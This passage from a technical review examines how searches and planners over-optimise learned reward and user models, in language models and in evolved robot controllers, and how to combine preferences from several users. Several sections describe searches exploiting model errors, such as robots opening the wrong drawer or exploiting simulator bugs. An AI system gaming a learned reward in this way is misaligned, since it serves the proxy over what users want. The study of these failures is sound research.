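No published study seems to have measured this kind of over-optimisation in evolved robot controllers. The crowd-navigation robot that never reached its goal under a learned reward model may be a related case, though that model may also have lacked the measurements it needed. Studies have measured over-optimisation carefully in language models and in robots that learn or plan in other ways.

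Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of written answers, and they trained smaller models on the labels. They then generated n answers to each prompt and kept the one that a smaller model scored highest. As n grew, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the original ones. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Larger models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more selection. Since the gold model was right by definition, the experiment couldn't include misled judges.

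*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much extra comparisons can increase the gain. Its theory assumes that the candidates' qualities are independent and normally distributed. If all candidates are eligible, the average gain from M comparisons is at most √(2 ln(1 + 2M)) standard deviations. This limit is 2.9 for 30 comparisons and 3.6 for 300, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by only a quarter. The paper's language-model tests, which used a large model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, closely fitted this slow growth. The limits for 30 and 300 comparisons are only a rough guide for robots, because the theory assumes that judging one candidate reveals nothing about the others, whereas a user model depends on similar behaviours having similar quality.

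Bakshi and Bose's experiments are the closest to controller evolution. At each time step, their planner makes 256 random variations on a plan from a controller trained to imitate demonstrations. It simulates each variation, scores it with the learned model, and acts on a weighted average of the plans. The weights strongly favour the top-scoring plans in hard search and are more even in gentle search.

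The table gives the average true return on two tasks with a simulated robot arm, followed by the number of successful runs. A script gave the preferences for two of the columns. For the third, one of the researchers judged 300 pairs without knowing their true ranking.

| | Drawer, 500 scripted answers | Drawer, 300 human answers | Plate-sliding, 500 scripted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no search | 898; 10 of 10 | 898; 10 of 10 | 1,111; 10 of 10 |
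| Hard search, true reward | 1,090; 10 of 10 | 1,090; 10 of 10 | 1,139; 10 of 10 |
| Gentle search, learned model | 707; 18 of 20 | 851; 20 of 20 | 950; 20 of 20 |
| Hard search, learned model | 504; 11 of 20 | 216; 0 of 20 | 436; 15 of 20 |
| Hard search, penalty for disagreement | 801; 10 of 10 | 261; 1 of 10 | 406; 8 of 10 |
| Search strength set from 100 extra pairs | 840; 50 of 50 | 852; 50 of 50 | 959; 50 of 50 |

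Searching harder improved results with the true reward but made them much worse with the learned model. The cross-entropy method repeatedly samples plans around the best ones so far, which makes it the closest of the tested planners to an evolution strategy. It was the strongest planner with the true reward, but with the learned model it was the worst on the arm, scoring 68 on plate-sliding and never succeeding.

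The model trained on human answers did worst in the drawer task even though it predicted 97% of held-back answers correctly. Bakshi and Bose traced the poor result to 55 pairs that the judge couldn't tell apart. When they ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well when they dropped 55 pairs at random, but never opened the drawer when they dropped the 55 close pairs. Letting a user answer "about the same" may prevent mistakes, but in this task the search depended on the order of those close pairs.

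High accuracy on held-back answers does little to rule out this problem, because those answers concern the same kinds of behaviour as the training data. The model trained on 500 scripted answers got 88% of held-back pairs right, but its scores for the planner's proposals correlated at only 0.07 with their true returns.

A rising success rate can also hide the problem. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to open the middle drawer, using a general-purpose model that scores camera images against a written instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. When they trained it on the simulator's record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points. On a real robot arm, training with the learned model raised wrong-drawer failures from 8% to 24% of trials.

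The model scored the wrong drawer no higher than the right one, but it scored both well above the usual failures, in which the robot achieved very little. Training therefore replaced those failures with a mixture of right and wrong drawers. Selection in evolution should work the same way. An overrated controller can spread without outscoring the good ones, as long as it outscores its competitors, which early in a run are mostly failures.

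### Asking about what the search now produces

The most direct remedy is to keep asking the user about new behaviours. Christiano and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, using a script that answered 700 questions per run based on the true reward. Performance was poor when they collected all the answers at the start of training. In the video game Pong, collecting them all at the start sometimes produced a program that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies were very long.

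Fresh comparisons don't have to increase the total number of answers. Bakshi and Bose kept the total for the drawer at 500 comparisons but used half of them on behaviours the planner had produced with an early version of the model. The return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. The drawback is that the user has to stay available throughout the run.

Gao and colleagues use the reinforcement learning version of their curve to estimate the benefit of retraining the model. If the search covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a newly trained model for each, the true score is βd ln(k) higher than with a single stage, so each doubling of k adds the same amount. They derived this under simplifying assumptions and did not test it. Retraining also doesn't remove the ordinary noise in the worked example, because each new model has its own errors.

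Evolutionary searches that use a fast model in place of a slow fitness function have long done something similar. Gallotta, Arulkumaran and Soros (2022), in *Surrogate Infeasible Fitness Acquirement FI-2Pop for Procedural Content Generation*, note that such searches typically re-evaluate some or all of the current generation with the true fitness function and retrain the model on the results. Liu and colleagues follow a stricter rule. Their model only decides which candidates to test, and no candidate joins the population without a real evaluation. On average over five design tasks, their system needed 59% fewer real evaluations to reach 99% of the improvement made by a search without the model. If the evaluator were a person, she would have to judge every new member of the population. Powers and colleagues ask about every candidate, which removes the model's errors but takes tens of thousands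 of answers.

The wall system shows the user the fittest controller she hasn't seen, which is a good way to catch overrated controllers because they tend to be near the top. But the correction is slow. If placing a controller takes six answers, evolution will run for about 600 more generations before the model can learn from those answers.

### Several models that can disagree

A program can train several models on the same user answers and lower a controller's score when the models' predictions for it differ. The predictions should be similar near the behaviours the user has judged and may differ elsewhere. This takes more training time but no extra answers from the user.

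Bakshi and Bose subtracted one standard deviation of five models' scores from their average. On the drawer task with scripted answers, this raised the return under hard search from 504 to 801, but it hardly helped with human answers and didn't help at all on plate-sliding. Models trained on the same answers can make the same mistake. At the wall, all five might learn that further right is always better and give the runaway robot a high score. In Bakshi and Bose's tests, the disagreement between models understated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

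A penalty for disagreement also discourages exploration, because the models might disagree about new behaviour, such as that of the first robot to round the wall. Christiano and colleagues instead used disagreement among three models to choose queries, but on some tasks this did worse than choosing at random.

### Staying close to judged behaviours

Another option is to penalise any controller whose descriptor is far from those of all the judged controllers. This also needs no extra answers, but it reduces exploration even more directly. If every judged robot is in front of the wall, a strict limit would reject any robot that gets past it.

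Preference-based Policy Learning instead gives a bonus for unfamiliar behaviour. This pushes the search towards behaviours for which the model is least reliable, but the program then shows the user its chosen controller, so she can correct a bad choice at the next demonstration.

The evidence for distance limits is weak. When Gao and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original language model, the true score at any distance was no better than without it. The penalty acted like stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Distance is also an unreliable sign of error. On a window-opening task, Bakshi and Bose's robot was mostly in states unlike the labelled data even without search, and search still improved its performance.

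Their safest method limits the search according to how well the model ranks the planner's current proposals. It takes 100 pairs of proposals, finds the share c that the model orders correctly, and estimates the correlation between predicted and true returns as sin(π(c − ½)). If c is 50%, the estimated correlation is 0 and the planner doesn't search. At 75%, the estimate rises to 0.71, which allows a fairly strong search.

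This rule produced the last row of the table. In the column for human answers, it succeeded by not searching. It also used true returns to rank the 100 pairs, which nobody would have on a real task. When the person who had trained the model ranked them instead, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, because her rankings can't reveal a bias that the model learned from her. Correcting for the many pairs she called equal restored success in all 10 runs. For an evolving population, collecting 100 extra answers would take more than three times as long as a half-hour run at the wall.

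### Fewer generations between queries

Evolution at the wall runs for about 100 generations between answers, long enough for it to find a behaviour the model wrongly rates highly and spread it before the user can respond. Querying her every 10 generations would require 310 answers over a run of 3,100 generations, or about five hours of her time at one a minute. The program could instead pause until she answers. That would not require more answers, but the search would explore less in the same half hour, and the new robots would look more like the old ones, making them harder for her to compare.

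Stopping earlier can make the winner worse. In the worked example, going from 3,000 candidates to 300 narrows the gap between score and true quality from 2.5 to 2.0, but it also lowers the winner's true quality from 2.5 to 2.0. Stopping earlier helps only if the search has gone so far that true quality is falling. The model's scores can't show when that happens, but the user's answers might. If she keeps ranking the fittest new controller below older ones, the program could run fewer generations before the next query. Nobody has tested such a rule on evolved controllers.

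### Keeping task fitness

Task fitness doesn't depend on the user model, so it can count against a controller that the model overrates, without requiring any answers from the user. The robot that runs past the wall, for example, scores poorly for closeness to the target, however highly the model rates it.

The wall system, though, multiplies task fitness by the user model's score, so a large enough model error can still make a poor controller win. Treating the two as separate objectives keeps the controller with the highest task fitness, however wrong the model is. Cao and colleagues cap the learned correction, which limits the damage from model errors but also limits how far a correct user model can override a bad fitness formula.

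Keeping task fitness also preserves its mistakes, so the more weight it has, the harder it is for the user to lead the search away from the wall. Fitness formulas can have loopholes too. Powers and colleagues describe a simulated robot rewarded for jumping high. The search can exploit errors in the physics simulator so that parts of the robot's body fly to great heights. This satisfies the formula, but anyone watching would reject it.

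## Combining users who agree and users who do not

A second user can provide more answers in the same half hour. If both users want the same thing, the program can train one model on twice as many answers. But if they want different things, pooling their answers gives the model contradictory data, and the search may produce robots that neither user likes. Whether two users agree usually isn't known in advance, so the program has to infer it from their answers.

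Bernatskiy and colleagues built a two-user version of the wall system that tries to combine users' preferences whether or not they agree. They thought disagreement could be useful because, if one user favours robots that head for the right end of the wall and the other favours robots that head for the left, each may have seen a real way round, and the search can try both.

### Three models for two users

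The program trains three comparators: one on the first user's answers, one on the second user's, and a joint model on both. At the start, it shows the two fittest controllers to the first user and the next two to the second. Each user then builds her own ranking by binary search. Neither user sees a controller the other has judged, so the joint model learns from as many different behaviours as possible.

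When a user finishes placing a controller, the program retrains her model and the joint model. As in the single-user system, training fails if the network still gets a stored comparison wrong after the maximum number of passes through the data. If both users have judged the same number of controllers, the joint model's maximum is twice an individual model's, and each of its passes covers twice as much data.

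The program then chooses a preference score for each controller by a simple rule:

- If training the joint model succeeded, use the joint model's score.
- Otherwise, use the higher of the two individual models' scores.

The rule is based on the assumption that if one network can fit both users' answers, they are probably guiding the search to the same place. Taking the higher score protects a controller that only one user likes. For example, if the models give a robot on the left 0.05 and 0.90, its score is 0.90. Averaging would give it 0.475, about the same as a robot that neither user cares about.

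### What happened in 900 runs

Hornby and Bongard give the results in their project report. As in the single-user runs, each simulated user answered once a minute for 30 minutes. When the users agreed, both preferred the robot further right, and when they disagreed, the second user preferred it further left.

| Simulated users | Successful runs | Generations per run | Generations using the joint model |
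|---|---|---|---|
| One | 53 of 300 (17.7%) | 3,125 | – |
| Two who agree | 86 of 300 (28.7%) | 2,591 | 69% |
| Two who want opposite routes | 25 of 300 (8.3%) | 2,482 | 53% |

Compared with the single-user runs, adding a second user who agreed with the first raised the success rate by about 60%, and adding one who disagreed cut it by about half. Both differences are statistically significant. The generations per run are the published totals divided by 300, because the published averages don't match those totals.

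No non-experts took part, because programs gave all the answers, but the project report's abstract describes the result as two "non-experts" developing controllers faster than one user alone or two users acting independently. The claim about independent users is also doubtful. If two users each ran a separate search with a 17.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 32% (1 − 0.823²). That is slightly higher than the 28.7% for two users working together, though the difference could be due to chance.

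Two separate searches would need twice as much computing time, so sharing a search may still be better when there is only one computer. But the results show no benefit from sharing for two users who each have a computer. If they favour opposite routes, they should probably search separately. Assuming that a user who prefers the left does as well alone as one who prefers the right, two separate searches would again have a 32% chance of at least one success, against 8.3% for a shared search.

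The two users who agreed followed the same rule, so they were in effect one user answering twice as fast. Splitting the answers between two rankings also produced fewer ordered pairs than a single ranking could have. If every placement took the maximum number of answers, the two users' rankings of nine controllers each would yield 72 pairs, while one user giving 60 answers could rank 14 controllers, which yields 91. The experiment shows that more answers help, but it doesn't test whether two people contribute anything that one faster person would not.

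### Why the joint model fitted opposite answers

Hornby and Bongard expected the joint model to have a higher error than the individual models when users disagreed. Instead, its training often succeeded, and it guided the search in 53% of generations in those runs. The next table shows how this can happen with six robots, numbered from left to right. The first user judges robots 1, 3 and 5 and prefers those further right. The second judges robots 2, 4 and 6 and prefers those further left.

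| Robot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User who judged it | First | Second | First | Second | First | Second |
| Scores that fit all the answers | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

These scores rank robot 5 above 3 and 3 above 1, as the first user wants, and 2 above 4 and 4 above 6, as the second wants. But they don't describe either user's taste. The scores rank robot 6 last, though the first user would like it best. A model like this rates a new robot according to which judged robots it happens to resemble.

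The network is flexible enough to learn such a pattern. It has 156 connection weights, while two rankings of nine controllers provide only 72 ordered pairs to fit. If both users had judged robots 1 and 3, the network would have had to produce opposite outputs for the same inputs, and its training would have failed.

The joint model was in use only slightly more often when the users agreed than when they disagreed, so its use is only weak evidence that they agree. If agreement and disagreement were equally likely beforehand, finding the joint model in use at a random moment would raise the probability of agreement from 50% to 57%.

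The rule also made the opposite mistake, rejecting the joint model in 31% of generations when the users agreed. This probably did less harm, because both individual models were then learning to prefer the right.

### Other possible causes

Hornby and Bongard also blame the extra computing, but this can't explain much of the failure. With two users, the program must train three models instead of one, which leaves less time for evolution. The second simulated user also ran on the same computer, which may have slowed the search further. However, runs with users who agreed needed nearly the same amount of computing. They completed only 4% more generations than runs with users who disagreed, but succeeded more than three times as often.

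The paper's other explanation is that taking the higher score splits the population into two groups, with about 15 controllers for each route, and so enlarges the Pareto front. It isn't obvious why the split would do this, because the search still compares controllers only on age and fitness.

The higher-score rule also narrows the range of preference scores when one model is nearly the reverse of the other, an effect they don't discuss. A controller that scores 0.1 on the first model then scores about 0.9 on the second, so the higher score is almost never below 0.5, and robots in the middle get the worst scores. The rule still favours the two ends of the wall, but the ratio between the highest and lowest preference scores falls from about 59 to about 2, so task fitness has more influence on which robots survive. On a deceptive task, that could send the search back to the wall.

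The published results don't separate the harm done by the joint model from the harm done by the higher-score rule. A direct test would use the higher score throughout some of the runs with opposing users. If the success rate of those runs rose to that of runs with a single user, the joint model would be the main cause of the harm.

Of the 25 successful runs with opposing users, at least 10 took the right-hand route and at least 9 took the left. Hornby and Bongard take this as indirect support for the idea that a search can find and compare both users' solutions. The counts do show that both routes work and that neither user completely dominated, but because they are totals across different runs, they don't show that any single run found both routes.

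### Finding out whether users agree

The simplest remedy is to show both users some of the same pairs and compare their answers. The wall experiments avoided this overlap, partly because it could hide the overfitting that Hornby and Bongard wanted to detect. That reason does not apply to a system for real users.

If users always answered consistently, one well-chosen pair would be enough to tell whether two users agree. The pair could be a robot at each end of the wall, for example. But real users make mistakes. If each user answers wrongly 10% of the time, two users who agree will give the same answer to a shared pair 82% of the time, and two with opposite preferences will do so 18% of the time. A majority rule over five shared pairs would misclassify about 4% of users. This would use five of each user's 30 answers, but those answers could still train that user's own model.

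The choice of pairs matters because two users may agree about most things. Both will prefer a robot that walks to one that falls over, and a test using only such pairs would show no conflict. The program should also compare the answers directly instead of waiting for the joint model's training to fail. A failed training run takes the maximum number of passes, and one mistaken answer on a shared pair could block the joint model for the rest of the search.

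*Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) describes a method for learning from a crowd in which several people answer each query. It includes a proof of concept for finding minority viewpoints and grouping users from their answers alone. However, people who all answer the same questions provide much less variety than people who answer different ones.

A second remedy is to test the joint model on answers it hasn't seen, which would be one way to follow Hornby and Bongard's suggestion of measuring the model's success differently. The program would have to hold out whole controllers rather than individual comparisons, because a model trained on "A over B" and "B over C" could predict "A over C" without having learned anything general. With only nine controllers in each ranking, though, holding out two leaves little to train on.

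The program could also test each individual model on the other user's answers. This takes no extra answers and almost no extra computing, because both models already exist. In the wall task, a model that has learned "further right is better" should predict the other user's answers well if that user also prefers the right, and get most of them wrong if that user prefers the left. Nobody seems to have tried this test on the wall task, and it would be unreliable early on, before either model has learned much.

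### Grouping many users

With more than two users, a program can group people who want similar things and train one model per group. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* describes PREC, a method that does this even when users have judged different behaviours, as they do at the wall. Users label each behaviour "good" or "bad" instead of comparing pairs.

PREC first learns a behaviour descriptor from everyone's recorded behaviours, without using the labels. A network learns to predict how the robot's state will change at the next step, so mistakes in the labels can't distort the descriptor. The program then chooses a number of groups, K, gives each a score predictor, and repeats two steps:

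1. For each user, calculate how well each group's model explains her labels, and assign her to the best one.
2. Retrain each group's model, giving full weight to the labels of its own members and a small weight to everyone else's.

Suppose a user has labelled ten behaviours. One group's model gives each of her labels a probability of 0.7, and another's gives each a probability of 0.4. Her ten labels together are then 1.75¹⁰, or about 270, times as probable under the first model. If both groups were equally likely at the start, the probability that she belongs to the first is more than 99%. The small weight for outsiders in the second step keeps the model of a group with only one or two members from fitting their mistakes too closely.

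In tests on simulated walking and running robots, PREC grouped users by their preferences more accurately than competing methods. When labels were few and noisy, its controllers also served users better overall than one shared controller or a separate one for each user. This makes sense because a shared controller doesn't reflect minority preferences, and individual models have too little data.

PREC doesn't determine the number of groups, K, so it leaves open whether two users should be grouped together. Setting K to 1 assumes that they agree, while setting it to 2 allows them to differ but may give each model only one person's answers.

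### Reversing an opponent's answers

Someone who consistently prefers the wrong behaviour still provides useful information, because the program can reverse her answers. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, propose a method that learns one reward for everyone and a trust value, α, for each judge. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(R(A) − R(B))))

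This is the Bradley-Terry model with a trust value, α, added for each judge. If A's reward is one unit higher than B's, a judge with α = 1 picks A 73% of the time, one with α = 0 picks at random, and one with α = −1 picks A 27% of the time. Training fits the reward and the trust values together, and the judges don't need to answer the same questions.

Reversing every reward and every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the method can't determine from the answers alone which judges are right. It therefore assumes that reliable judges outnumber those who give reversed answers. In artificial tests that met this condition, the method found the correct direction about 99% of the time. On four simulated control tasks with reversed answers, it also did better than methods that look for individual wrong answers.

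When two users have opposing preferences, there is no majority to follow. This might not matter at the wall, because the robot can get around it on either side, and reversing one user's answers would give the program twice as much data about left and right. But it would reverse all of that user's answers, including those on which the two agree. If both dislike robots that fall over, the program would wrongly infer that one of them likes it. Reversal also treats a legitimate preference as an error, which is acceptable only when the user is mistaken.

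*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mixes the scores of four reward models, with weights that depend on the behaviour. Its training data included comparisons of simulated robots made by real people, from a pool of up to 100 annotators. It had the highest average results in each of three sets of tasks, although no method was best on every task.

The weights depend on the behaviour and not on who is judging it, so the combined model still makes the same prediction for every user. If half the users prefer the left route and half prefer the right, the best it can predict for that pair is 50%. It can handle users who apply different standards to different kinds of behaviour, but it can't satisfy two users with opposite preferences.

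### Crowds that design robots

Bongard's laboratory at the University of Vermont has also worked with real crowds, but it asked them to design robots rather than judge pairs. Wagy (2016), in *Enabling Machine Science Through Distributed Human Computing*, describes an early test with 57 volunteers. They drew lines between the joints of a four-legged robot to choose which should move in step, and a simple search then adjusted the timing of each group of joints. Volunteers who could see other people's designs and scores got their robots to travel further than those who worked alone, though the groups were small (26 and 31 people) and the difference was barely statistically significant.

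In a larger experiment, described in *Combining Computational and Social Effort for Collaborative Problem Solving*, Wagy and Bongard (2015) recruited unpaid volunteers through Reddit to design the robot's body. The volunteers joined dots on a 5 × 5 grid, which allows about a trillion bodies. The computer turned each line into a body part, searched for a way to make the robot move, and measured how far it travelled in 15 seconds.

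Wagy and Bongard compared 384 people who shared designs with 367 who worked alone, using 2,839 trials from each group. They then searched much harder for good controllers for each group's 30 best bodies. The sharing group's bodies travelled 16.5 times the length of a body part on average, against 14.5 for the others. After more trials, the sharing group's best robot reached 31.7. An evolutionary algorithm that designed both bodies and controllers never got past 28.0 in 500 runs.

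People strongly favoured symmetrical bodies, which probably helped them beat the algorithm. Of the crowd's 30 best designs, 25 were perfectly symmetrical, compared with only one of the algorithm's 30 best. Symmetry doesn't explain why sharing helped, though. In the comparison between the two groups of people, 27 of the 30 best designs by those working alone were symmetrical, compared with 22 for those who shared. Wagy and Bongard think that participants avoided poor designs, improved good ones, or spent more computing time on promising ones, but the researchers can't say which mattered most.

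Disagreement did little harm in this system because everyone had the same measurable goal. If one person favoured long legs and another short ones, the computer could test both. It can also check which route at the wall gets a robot to the target. But if one user wants a fast walk and the other a gentle one, measuring distance cannot show which is better, and the program needs to evolve a controller for each user.

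Wagy also used the crowd's designs to guide an automatic search, a method he calls "crowdseeding". When he added symmetry as a second objective, the search produced robots that travelled further than those evolved for distance alone. An objective that combined symmetry with the number of separate pieces in the body gave a clearer improvement. In effect, symmetry served as a very simple user model for the whole crowd. Such a model can mislead the search if everyone shares the same mistaken idea. Wagy and Bongard acknowledge that the best bodies may not be symmetrical, in which case people's shared preference would lead evolution to a local optimum.
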